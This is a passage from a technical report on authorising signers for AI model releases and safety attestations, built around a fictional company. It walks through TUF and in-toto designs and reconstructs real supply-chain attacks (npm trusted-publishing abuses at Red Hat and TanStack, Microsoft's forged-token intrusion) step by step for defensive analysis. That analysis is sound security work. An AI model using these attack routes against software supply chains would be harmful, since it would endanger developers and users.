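TUF has no equivalent of a trust schema's variables, which match the model in an artefact's name to the model in the key's name, so Northlake has to write a separate delegation for each model and kind of artefact. With ten models and three kinds of artefact, it needs 30 delegations, while its schema needs three artefact rules however many models there are. Northlake can't solve this by giving all its officers the broader pattern `*/release/*/*`, because TUF wouldn't check the first part of the path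 against the officer's key, and a Borealis officer could sign Atlas releases.

The longer list lets a reviewer see exactly which keys may sign an Atlas release, whereas a schema shows only the pattern their names must match. Removing Ben requires one new targets file that omits his key. With a schema, his certificate stays valid until it expires, unless verifiers have another way to learn that Northlake has revoked it.

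TUF's thresholds are also limited to keys in the same role, as Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos (2023) point out in *Artemis*. Northlake might want two officers and Dana to approve each release. If it put Dana's key and the three officers' keys in one role with a threshold of three, the officers could approve a release without her. Artemis extends TUF so that software can require several roles to agree on the same file. The design is part of Uptane, a standard for updating the software in cars, so it has been used in practice.

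### How many PyPI users a break-in would expose

Unlike Northlake's own repository, a public repository has strangers registering new projects every day and expecting to publish immediately. If administrators sign each new delegation with an offline key, the newcomers have to wait. If the server signs delegations with an online key, an intruder can rewrite all of them and assign any popular package to their own key.

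Kuppusamy, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2016), in *Diplomat*, combine the two. Their most secure arrangement has three roles, which the software searches in this order:

1. Claimed projects. Developers sign their own packages, and administrators use an offline key to sign the delegations to them. This delegation is terminating.
2. Rarely updated projects. Administrators sign these packages with an offline key, which delays new versions. This delegation is terminating too.
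3. New projects. The server signs the delegations immediately with an online key. Every few weeks, administrators move these projects to the first role.

An intruder on the server can therefore change only projects that registered since the administrators last moved them. To estimate how many people that would affect, the study used PyPI's logs of package requests from March 21 to April 19, 2014. It supposed that an attacker controlled PyPI and all its online keys for the whole month without anyone noticing. A user counted as exposed after downloading even one package that the attacker could have altered. *Diplomat* reports these results, here converted where necessary from the share protected to the share exposed:

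| Arrangement | Users exposed |
|---|---|
| PyPI signs everything with online keys | All |
| Developers of the most popular 1% of projects (406 projects) sign | 27% |
| Developers of the most popular 10% sign | 4% |
| The three roles above | Under 1% |

The second row is the most useful for a repository with few staff, because persuading 406 projects to sign would have protected nearly three-quarters of users. If downloads on a model hub are as concentrated, a few hundred publishers could protect a similar share of its users by signing.

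These results were calculated from logs rather than measured in a trial, and they assume that developers keep their own keys safe and that users' software enforces the delegations. Getting developers to sign is also hard. At the time, only 4% of PyPI projects listed a signature, and only 0.7% of users downloaded one to check. The three-role arrangement partly avoids the need for developers to sign by having administrators sign for those who rarely publish.

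### PyPI's two proposals

The same group wrote two formal proposals for PyPI. One, *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), has PyPI sign every package with online keys, so developers don't have to do anything. This protects users from a dishonest mirror, but not from an intruder on PyPI's server. The proposal assumes that attackers can't steal the online keys.

Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues (2014) drop that assumption in *PEP 480* and add developers' keys, using offline delegations for established projects much as Diplomat does. They warn that signing one package gives little protection if it depends on unsigned packages, because an attacker needs to change only one of those. They also expect developers who have to manage keys by hand to ignore signing, so they suggest deriving the key from a second password.

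PEP 458 is accepted and PEP 480 is still a draft. EuroPython's *It’s happening* (2024), the notice for a talk that July, states that PEP 458 had not reached production. Open Source Security (2025) reported in May that PyPI had still not implemented it. Moore and colleagues were therefore premature in listing PyPI among TUF's users in 2023.

The proposal was on hold in 2019 until the Python Software Foundation found funding, and implementing it was also an obstacle. Kairo de Araujo, who had tried to build TUF into PyPI, went on to develop Repository Service for TUF, a separate program that maintains the signed lists while the files stay where they are. This would suit a model hub because it wouldn't have to move its weights. Other ready-made tools are less dependable. Petrov (2026) looked at servers for distributing the root of a private Sigstore service and found that one made new keys at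 every restart, and that running several copies of it could produce different roots.

Meanwhile PyPI adopted Sigstore attestations, which require much less work from developers. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), those who already published through PyPI's Trusted Publishing would probably not have to change anything. But users can't check whether a newer version exists from an attestation, as they can with TUF's timestamp and snapshot roles.

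### Errors in the tough client

A delegation protects users only if their software enforces it. The TUF library tough, from Amazon's AWS Labs, failed to enforce delegations in three ways.

OSV's *GHSA-v4wr-j3w6-mxqc* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that tough ignored the terminating flag. In the website example, Ines's software would have continued past the officers' role and accepted the web team's false Atlas 1.1, even though Northlake had set the flag correctly. AWS Labs fixed this in version 0.20.0.

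The second error would have defeated the two-officer rule. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-6966* (2026), someone could meet a delegated role's threshold by copying one valid signature. Ada could have signed a release list once, included that signature twice, and published the list alone. TUF's specification requires software to count each key only once.

A third entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-6967*, reports that tough didn't check the expiry dates, hashes or lengths of lists signed by delegated roles, although it did check them for the top-level targets file. Version 0.22.0 fixed both of the later errors.

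All three errors affected delegated roles, so a test with only the top-level roles would have missed them. A test with genuine releases would also have missed them, because tough accepted those correctly. Northlake can find such errors before its users do by testing each client it recommends with bad lists, including one with a duplicated signature and one that has expired.

### in-toto layouts

TUF can show that the right people approved Atlas 1.0, but not whether Dana tested those weights first. A related framework, in-toto, covers the production steps. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a paper on registries for AI packages, describes in-toto as extending TUF to check that an authorised party performed each step. OMS manifests use in-toto's statement format, but an OMS signature includes no rules about steps.

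Those rules are in a layout, a file that the project's owner signs. It lists the steps, the keys that may perform each one, and how files pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record, called a link, with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A short layout for Atlas could read as follows, in simplified notation, with atlas.json as the manifest of the weights:

```
train:    key TRAIN, threshold 1
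  in      ALLOW data/*
  out     CREATE atlas.json

evaluate: key DANA, threshold 1
  in      MATCH atlas.json  WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
  out     CREATE report.json

release:  keys ADA BEN CLEO, threshold 2
  in      MATCH atlas.json  WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
          MATCH report.json WITH PRODUCTS FROM evaluate
  out     MATCH atlas.json  WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
```

The full layout also needs a `REQUIRE` rule for each file that must be present and a final `DISALLOW *` in each list to reject any other file.

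Ines's software checks the signature and expiry date on the layout, then checks that each step has enough valid links. The two officers' links must list the same files. A "release" link from the training service doesn't count, because its key isn't listed for that step. The software then compares hashes from one step to the next. If Northlake trained Atlas for another week after Dana's test, the manifest she recorded would no longer match the one from training, and verification would fail.

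The layout above shows that Dana signed a report, but not that Atlas passed. An in-toto inspection, which is a command that the user's software runs during verification, could read the score if the report had a fixed format for it. A link contains only what its signer reports, so the training service could leave a data file out of its list and the hashes would still match.

Whoever signs the layout can delete the evaluation step or replace Dana's key with a friendlier evaluator's. Northlake could distribute the layout through TUF so that users always get the current version, but the company would still write the rules for its own evaluation.

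### TUF and model hubs

Model signing already relies on TUF indirectly, because Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys of its certificate authority, Fulcio. A user who checks a Sigstore signature on a model therefore depends on TUF to know which Fulcio keys to accept. Sigstore's five root keys, which are held at different organisations, are TUF root keys.

It is unclear whether any hub uses TUF for the models themselves. The large hubs describe other methods to users, such as NVIDIA's company certificate and Hugging Face's "Verified" badge on commits.

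A hub could adopt Diplomat's arrangement by using an offline key to delegate northlake/* to Northlake's keys, with the terminating flag set. An intruder on the hub's server could then delete Atlas or temporarily hide a new version, but couldn't replace Atlas. Users would need only the hub's root, not one from every developer.

The holders of the hub's offline keys could still assign northlake/* to someone else. Northlake could avoid that by running its own TUF repository, but users would then need its root from a source they trust. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that TUF assumes a single trusted repository and has no way to establish a registry's identity or its right to a set of names. TUF also would not stop an impostor from registering a similar name, as the owner of Open-OSS did.

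## How much a narrow limit helps when a signer is compromised

Northlake can use any of these designs to keep its training key from signing a release, though some need extra rules in the user's software. Defenders argue that such limits contain the damage when someone takes over a signer. Critics reply that no such limit stops an intruder inside the authorised process, because the signature comes from the right key and covers the right name.

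Three intrusions show how far each side is right. Two in 2026 hit npm, the main JavaScript package registry, which GitHub owns, and one in 2023 hit Microsoft's email service. The npm cases most resemble an automated model release, which might use the same GitHub workflows, login tokens and Sigstore certificates.

### Trusted publishing

A workflow that publishes packages used to need a stored password or token, which a thief could copy and use until someone revoked it. In July 2025 npm introduced an alternative called trusted publishing, in which the workflow logs in with a short-lived token, much as it does when it signs through Sigstore. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) lists the details that a package's owner enters in advance. With GitHub as the build service, publishing goes as follows:

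1. The owner tells npm which GitHub organisation, repository and workflow filename may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token that contains these details and others, including the branch (one of several parallel versions of the repository's files).
3. The workflow sends the token to npm, which compares it with the owner's entry and accepts the package if the required details match.
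4. If both the package and the repository are public, npm also publishes a provenance attestation, signed through Sigstore, which records where the build ran.

Step 3 is an authorisation rule, with npm as the verifier. It ties a package name to a workflow, just as authorised(K, N) ties an artefact name to a key. PyPI's version checks the same details.

The rule has no field for the branch, and npm's current documentation still lists none. To restrict the branch, an owner has to set up a GitHub environment (a named group of settings for releases), tell GitHub which branches may use it, and give its name to npm. When a release is published, npm then checks the name, and GitHub blocks other branches from using the environment.

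### A throwaway branch at Red Hat

On June 1, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages that Red Hat uses to build the web interface of its cloud console. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the intrusion to a GitHub account the attacker took over through a malicious extension for VS Code, a code editor. Red Hat found no malicious version in its products.

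The stolen account could write to several repositories, but Red Hat required a review before accepting changes to their main branches. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BoostSecurity, reconstructs how the attacker avoided the review. The attacker created a new branch containing a counterfeit workflow with the same filename as the real one, and GitHub ran it immediately. npm accepted the packages because the repository and filename were the expected ones, and the attacker deleted the branch. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered each existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

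If the rule had also required the main branch, npm would have rejected all of these uploads. The attacker would then have needed to get malicious code past a reviewer, which is slower and much easier to notice. BoostSecurity infers from the successful uploads that Red Hat had not required an environment. Red Hat's account doesn't discuss its npm settings.

The case supports narrow limits, but the protection a branch rule gives depends on who controls the branch. In a project with one maintainer, a thief with that person's account can change the main branch directly. Even in a larger project, the rule fails if the stolen account can edit the environment's list of allowed branches. Adnan Khan, a researcher quoted by BoostSecurity, complains that trusted publishing has only made the GitHub credential the new thing to steal.

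Users could also have applied a narrower rule themselves. The attestations were valid and accurate, and one of them named the branch `oidc-61fff775`, which had existed for about a second. The package would have passed a check for a valid attestation from the expected repository, but not one that also required the main branch.

### TanStack, where every name was right

Three weeks earlier, on May 11, an attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes open-source tools for web applications. The uploads took about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes three steps:

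1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's workflows automatically ran the proposed code to measure its size. That code placed malicious files in a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time.
2. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the real release workflow on the main branch. The workflow loaded the cache and ran the malicious files.
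3. Those files searched the memory of the program that was running the workflow, found the login token there, and used it to upload packages straight to npm.

TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the malicious files made the tests fail. The uploads used TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing connection, as NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, also reports. The attacker didn't steal a stored npm token or edit the release workflow.

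The token listed the expected repository, workflow and main branch, so the rule that would have stopped the Red Hat attacker would not have stopped this attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blames TanStack for trusting a whole repository instead of one workflow on a protected branch. TanStack's account contradicts this, because the token came from the workflow and branch that a stricter rule would have required. A trust schema or a TUF delegation would also have accepted the packages.

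The critics are therefore right that a narrow limit could not have stopped this attack, but a limit did make it smaller. TanStack scanned all 295 of its packages and found malicious versions of only 42. Several large families of packages were unaffected, probably because TanStack publishes them from other repositories, which the stolen token didn't cover. A separate workflow and permission for each package might have reduced the number further. According to InfoQ (2026), developers criticized trusted publishing because an intruder in one workflow can create credentials for every package tied to its repository.

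Even that containment ended once people installed the packages, because the malware searched their computers for publishing credentials and used them to infect other projects. By the end of the day Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official TypeScript client of the AI company Mistral. Limiting a signer's scope restricts which artefacts an intruder can sign, but not what a malicious artefact can do once someone runs it.

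### Keeping the credential out of the build's reach

The TanStack attacker could use the token because the build and the token were in the same place. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF project, defines how well a build service should separate them. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero:

- Level 1 requires provenance that shows how someone built the package. It helps to catch mistakes.
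- Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the provenance. It addresses tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires a hardened build service. It addresses tampering during the build.

According to SLSA's analysis of the TanStack attack, the malicious packages' signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Several reports, including Unit 42's, had credited the packages with valid Level 3 provenance. The attack did three things that a Level 3 service must prevent a build from doing: altering a cache that another build uses, reaching the service's secrets (such as its signing key), and influencing the environment of a later build.

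The difference also changes whom a user must trust. At Level 2, the user relies on every developer who can influence the workflow, because code in the workflow may be able to access the signing identity. At Level 3, she relies on the operator of the build service. GitHub's current route to Level 3 has developers call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so she must also trust whoever controls that shared workflow.

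GitLab separates the signer from the job. According to *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, GitLab's own application writes the provenance after a job ends, then signs it through Sigstore with a token that belongs to the platform. Malicious code in the job could still corrupt the job's output, but it would not find that token in the job's memory.

A separate signer would have stopped the TanStack attack in the form it took. Without the token, the attacker would have had to wait for the normal publishing step, which never ran because the tests failed. TanStack admits it was lucky in this respect. A more careful attacker could have altered the packages while letting the tests pass, and a separate signer would then have signed the altered versions. Level 3 requires builds to be isolated from one another partly for this reason. In June 2026 GitHub closed the cache route the attacker used by stopping less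 trusted workflows from changing files that other workflows share.

Isolation would not have helped Red Hat, because the attacker wrote the workflow. Even a perfectly isolated build service would have run it and signed an accurate record of the result. SLSA 1.2 has a separate set of source levels for this problem, with attestations that describe how a change entered the repository and whether it met the review requirements. A user who also required these attestations could have rejected packages built from an unreviewed branch.

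The TanStack attacker extracted a trusted publishing token and published with it, although the documentation for trusted publishing still states that its tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". Short-lived tokens make it harder to use a stolen credential later, but an intruder already inside the workflow can use a token as soon as GitHub issues it.

### A person between upload and release

TanStack complains in its account that nobody reviews individual releases under trusted publishing. Once an owner has set it up, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain a token and publish. npm addresses this with staged publishing, which GitHub describes in *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The feature became generally available on May 22, 11 days after the TanStack attack and 10 days before the Red Hat attack.

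With staged publishing, the workflow uploads a package to a queue, and nobody can install it from npm until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. The owner can limit the workflow to staging, so npm rejects any attempt to publish directly, and the workflow's token can't approve anything in the queue. An intruder in the workflow can therefore stage a malicious release but can't publish it.

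Since September 3, 2026, new trusted-publishing connections have allowed only staging unless the owner also permits direct publishing. Connections made before May 20 can still publish directly, so many established packages will remain exposed until their owners change the setting.

BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the Red Hat attack. That is likely, but it depends on what the maintainer does with the approval request. According to npm's guide, the maintainer sees the package's name, version and hash, and can download the contents to inspect them. npm is also introducing a feature that lets one maintainer approve up to 100 packages with a single second-factor check. A batch can contain only one version of each package, so the 84 TanStack uploads would have needed just two approvals.

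Maintainers might have given those approvals easily, because the malicious uploads arrived a few minutes after a maintainer had merged a change that normally triggers the release workflow. A queue of new versions might not have looked strange then, but a maintainer who checked the workflow's result would have seen that the run had failed.

Approval also adds less protection if the attacker controls the approver's computer. BoostSecurity raises this possibility for Red Hat, without evidence, and notes that such an attacker might capture second-factor prompts. GitHub recommends approving from a trusted device. Requiring approval from someone other than the person who started the release would help more, but npm requires only one maintainer.

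### Microsoft's consumer key

In the oldest of the three cases, a verifier failed to apply a limit that already existed. A group known as Storm-0558 obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, and used it to forge tokens. In May and June 2023, the group read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

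Microsoft meant this key for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com addresses, but the forged tokens also opened business mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place. It told developers in its documentation to check which kind of account a key was for, but the software library it gave them checked only the signature. When the mail system's developers adopted the shared list of keys in 2022, they assumed the library did both checks.

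In the terms used for Northlake, the mail system computed valid(K, F, S) but never authorised(K, N). A verifier that accepts the training service's signature on a public release has the same flaw.

According to the board, the correct check would have made the intrusion "far narrower" and spared the State Department, the Commerce Department and every other business customer. This strongly supports narrow limits, because Microsoft had already designed separate keys and only needed to enforce the separation. But even a perfect scope check would have left the 503 personal accounts exposed, because the key was allowed to sign tokens for consumer accounts.

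Narrower keys can reduce that remaining exposure. The board recommends limiting some keys to a single customer each, so that a stolen key exposes only that customer. It also describes an Amazon system in which each signed request can authorise only one specific action.

The separation of keys also helped investigators, even though the mail system hadn't enforced it. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) notes that no Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key. Every token with that combination was forged, so investigators could search the records for all of them. The TanStack attacker stayed within the permitted scope, so the names in the attestations offered no such clue.

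Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft first thought the most likely source was a file left behind by a crashed program, but in March 2024 it added a correction saying it had found no such file containing the key.

### The three cases against five controls

The table below shows what each control would have done if it had been in place before the attack. A name rule specifies which signer may sign for which package or customer. A use restriction limits what a signature can be used for, such as opening consumer mail or placing a package in a queue.

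| Control | Red Hat | TanStack | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter name rule | Stops this route by excluding the throwaway branches | Doesn't stop it; separate permissions might reduce the number of packages | Reduces the damage if each customer has its own key |
| Use restriction | Keeps the packages in a queue if the workflow may only stage them | Keeps the packages in a queue if the workflow may only stage them | Protects business mail but not consumer mail |
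| Isolated signer | Doesn't stop it, because the attacker wrote the workflow | Stops it; a more careful attack also requires isolated builds | Unknown, because nobody knows how the key was lost |
| Threshold or human approval | Probably stops it, unless the attacker also controls the approver | Probably stops it if the approver inspects the packages | Impractical for a service that signs logins all day |
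| Public log | Reveals the wrong branch, but only if someone looks | Shows nothing unusual in the signer's identity | Unsuitable for private logins; a private record could expose forgeries |

No control clearly succeeds in every column. Samuel and colleagues define risk as the probability of theft multiplied by the damage, which helps explain the disagreement. Limiting a key's scope mostly reduces the damage, while isolating the signer reduces the probability that an intruder obtains the credential. A scope limit can therefore be useful even if it doesn't prevent a break-in, although the damage within that limit can still be large.

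The rule at Red Hat is a partial exception, because a missing condition let the attacker in. A branch condition would have made the attack less likely as well as less damaging. Adding one is little burden if every genuine release already comes from the main branch.

Logs can't prevent a signature, but alerts based on them could have shortened both npm attacks. BoostSecurity dates one group of malicious Red Hat releases to between about 10:55 and 14:24 UTC. An alert for any branch other than main would have come more than three hours before the last release. At TanStack the branch was correct, so that alert would have missed the attack. SLSA suggests looking for packages published during a failed run, which would have revealed it within minutes.

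Outside researchers reported the TanStack packages about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of them itself, because npm doesn't let owners remove packages that others depend on, so it had to ask npm's security team. This delay didn't endanger users who waited before installing new versions. Since July 2026, GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

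A different kind of record would help in a case like Microsoft's. The board reports that when Google issues login credentials, it gives many of them a unique identifier and stores that identifier in a database. A credential forged with a stolen key would have no entry there, so a service that checks the database can reject it even though its signature is valid. Northlake's training cluster could keep a similar list of the checkpoints it saved.

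### An automated release of Atlas

Suppose Northlake automates its releases with a GitHub workflow. The workflow fetches the checkpoint the release officers chose, adds the configuration file and tokenizer, writes the manifest, signs it through Sigstore and uploads everything to a model hub. If users' software accepts that one signature, the workflow can release Atlas on its own, and Northlake loses the protection of its two-officer rule.

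A tighter name rule is the easiest improvement. The verifier should require the exact repository, the release workflow and the main branch, and Northlake should require a review for every change to that branch. Atlas and Borealis should have separate release workflows, each allowed to publish only its own model. Then an intruder in the Borealis workflow couldn't publish Atlas, just as the TanStack attacker apparently couldn't publish packages from other repositories.

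The workflow's packaging step may run dozens of third-party programs, and a malicious one could alter the weights before the workflow hashes them. Northlake should therefore move the signing credential to a separate service that receives the finished manifest and runs none of those programs. Without other checks, this service would still sign a manifest of altered weights.

Model releases allow a further check that is harder with ordinary software. Building a program turns source code into different bytes, so checking the result usually requires rebuilding it independently. If Northlake saves its checkpoints in the format it releases, the weight files don't change. The signing service can compare their hashes with those in the training service's signed manifest and refuse to sign if any differ. It can also compare the configuration file and the tokenizer with copies that the officers approved.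 These checks would catch the malicious packaging program, even if every test passed. The hash comparison doesn't work if the workflow converts the weights to another format.

Two officers should then approve the release. This adds little work, because Atlas has only a few releases a year. The officers should take the expected manifest hash from the evaluation records, on computers that the workflow can't reach, because an intruder in the workflow could change what its approval page displays. The user's software should also require the officers' signatures, because an intruder at the hub can skip the approval if only the hub enforces it.

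Checkpoints are harder to protect because the training service signs them all day and nobody can approve each one. Northlake has to rely on isolation and a narrow scope. The narrow scope keeps a forged checkpoint from passing as a release if users' software checks the key's scope, which Microsoft's mail system failed to do. A forged checkpoint endangers the public if the officers select it for release. The signing service's hash checks would then all pass, because the weights were already bad when the training key signed them. The list of checkpoints that the cluster saved would expose a forgery made elsewhere, but not one made by an intruder who could also write to the list.

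## Who may sign an evaluation report or safety attestation

When two of Northlake's officers sign a set of weights as Atlas 1.0, those weights are Atlas 1.0, because the company has given the officers the power to decide that. Dana, the outside evaluator, can't make her report true by signing it. If she signs a statement that Atlas refuses to help build biological weapons, she may be honest, use the right key and still be wrong. Farah, whose key is equally good, could test the same weights and conclude the opposite.

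A rule for safety claims therefore has to state which kinds of claim each signer may make, and what happens when authorised signers disagree or a report is missing. The kind of claim also matters for ordinary software. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that an attestation's protection depends on the kind of fact it asserts, and that the most basic kind asserts only that an authorised publisher published the project.

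### Signer, predicate type and hash

Every attestation has a label for the kind of claim it makes, called a predicate type. Let K be the signing key, C the signed claim, S the signature, T the predicate type and H the hash of the weights' manifest. The decision is then:

accept(K, C, S) = valid(K, C, S) and authorised(K, T, H)

T and H come from inside the claim, and H must also match the model on the user's own disk. In the table below, each rejected claim has one wrong part:

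| Signer | Predicate type | Hash | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Test result | Atlas 1.0 | Accept |
| Training service | Test result | Atlas 1.0 | Reject: wrong signer for this type |
| Dana | Provenance | Atlas 1.0 | Reject: wrong type for this signer |
| Dana | Test result | An earlier candidate | Reject: wrong weights |

Northlake can't list the hashes in advance because every release has a new one. Its policy can instead specify who may sign each predicate type and take H from a manifest that two release officers have signed.

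### What Dana signs

Dana's report could use the in-toto statement format, which OMS also uses for manifests. With shortened hashes and type names, it might read:

```
{
  "_type": "Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "atlas-1.0", "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "redteam-4", "digest": { "sha256": "41ab..." } }
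    ],
    "passedTests": ["bio-refusal", "cyber-refusal"],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches the subject only by its hash, and the name is optional. If a statement lists hashes from several algorithms, a match on any one is enough. Ines's software should therefore accept only SHA-256, or an attacker could exploit a weaker hash listed beside it.

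The test-result type was designed for ordinary software tests. According to the generated documentation on pkg.go.dev, it has fields for an overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. It has no field for a score, a margin of error, or how hard the evaluator tried to draw out a dangerous ability. SLSA's *Software attestations* advises inventing a new predicate type if none fits, so Dana could define one called capability-eval.

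The hash of the weights also doesn't cover everything that affects a model's behaviour. Suppose Dana tested Atlas through Northlake's online service, where a filter blocks dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the filter. Dana can't solve this by listing the filter as a second subject, because the claim applies to each subject separately, and Ines's software would find a match even if she had only the weights.

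Dana should use a new predicate type to state that her result holds only with the filter. A program that expects the old type will then reject the report. If she instead added a field to the old type, an older program would skip the condition and accept the report, because in-toto's rules require software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise.

### A policy for claims about Atlas

In invented notation, Northlake's policy might read:

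```
H = hash of the Atlas manifest that two release officers signed

REQUIRE  capability-eval/v1  about H, signed by DANA
         suite redteam-4, result PASSED, under 180 days old
REQUIRE  risk-report/v1      about H, signed by NORTHLAKE-SAFETY
BLOCK    capability-eval/v1  about H, signed by DANA or FARAH
         result FAILED
IGNORE   every other claim
```

Leaving out the predicate type is an easy mistake. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) explains that its verification command used to succeed if an artefact had any attestation. A signed list of a program's components would have passed, even though people mostly used the command to find out where a program was built. GitHub changed the command to check for provenance unless the user names another type. A hospital that accepted any attestation from Northlake could similarly mistake a training record for a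 safety report.

The software also has to check the report's contents, because a report in which Atlas fails can still have the right signer, type and hash. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* shows how to write such a check for cosign. The user supplies a public key and a short policy file, and cosign rejects any attestation whose data or timestamp doesn't meet the policy.

### One signature for the outcome of many checks

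Ines may not want to collect and interpret a dozen attestations for every model. She could rely on a checking service, run for example by an association of hospitals, which examines them and signs the outcome. SLSA defines a format for this called a verification summary. It contains:

- the identity of the checker and the time of the check
- the artefact's hash and address
- the policy that the checker applied
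- the result, PASSED or FAILED, and the levels the artefact reached
- optionally, the attestations that the checker used.

Software must accept only particular pairs of signer and checker. For example, GitHub's key may sign for the GitHub Actions build service but not for Google's deployment service. The standard levels describe how securely someone built the software, but a checker may define others. The association could therefore add a level for models that meet its safety policy.

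A summary also lets a developer keep the underlying evidence private. This is useful for AI evaluations, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. But Ines now depends on one checker's judgement and on one key. She should also require the summary to include the policy's hash, because the format requires only an address for the policy, and the checker could later change the document there.

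### Whose key should count

Northlake's own safety staff have the best access to Atlas, including its training data, earlier versions and failed experiments. But they work for a company that earns money if Atlas is released, so their report is weak evidence on any point where the result could delay the release.

Northlake could instead certify Dana's key under its own root, which is convenient for users because they need only that root. Under the trust schema, Northlake could already decline to renew her certificate, but here it could also revoke it after an unfavourable report. Software that checks for revocation might then reject everything she has signed, including reports from before the dispute, unless it accepts a trusted timestamp showing that she signed them before the revocation.

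If Dana has a separate root, Northlake can't disable her key. But anyone can create a root, including a friendly institute that Northlake pays, so someone has to decide which evaluators are competent and independent. A government body, a model hub or an association of customers could accredit them. A hub may prefer evaluators who approve many models. The customers' interests are closest to Ines's, but their association may lack the expertise to judge someone who evaluates cyberattack skills, for example. The accreditor can limit each certificate to one field of testing and give it an expiry date.

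CoSAI leaves the choice of signers to the organisations that use models, and notes that any outside party can add claims about a model's capabilities as separate attestations. This approach avoids giving one accreditor power over the whole field. It works for a large hospital group with its own experts, but most users would have no basis for choosing between Dana and Farah.

A separate key also doesn't make the evaluator independent in other respects. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, AI companies give it access to models and tokens (usage credit), which it also uses for research and engineering. An evaluator that needs access for its next project has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

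The terms of publication matter even more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes state in their METR *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. After publishing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices at that time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

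Dana's attestation should therefore state what access she had, who paid her, and whether Northlake could redact or veto the report. Users would never see an attestation that Northlake vetoed, so they should give little weight to favourable reports from an evaluator whose work is subject to a veto.

For a release with serious risks, Ines should require one report from Northlake and one from Dana, signed under separate root keys. Northlake's report covers matters that only its staff can see, and Dana's provides some check on their judgement.

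### METR and Anthropic's August report

A policy has to handle disagreements between signers even when both are well informed, as one in 2026 shows. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold the company had set itself as making two years of progress in one. Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached it.

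*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

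METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR separately estimated that in October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Rodriguez gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review and thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to a quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

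Anthropic and METR published these reports without signing them as attestations. Even with valid signatures from authorised signers, users would still have had to decide whose judgement to follow. A simple pass or fail would have made the problem worse. An indicator of 1.97 passes a test for "below 2", but it gives almost no assurance that the true figure is below 2. A predicate type for such claims therefore needs fields for the estimate and its range.

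Signed hashes would have helped readers keep track of versions. METR's review depended on a private report that differed from the public one, and a signed review could have included the hash of each. The same issue had come up earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report. METR released an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report too.

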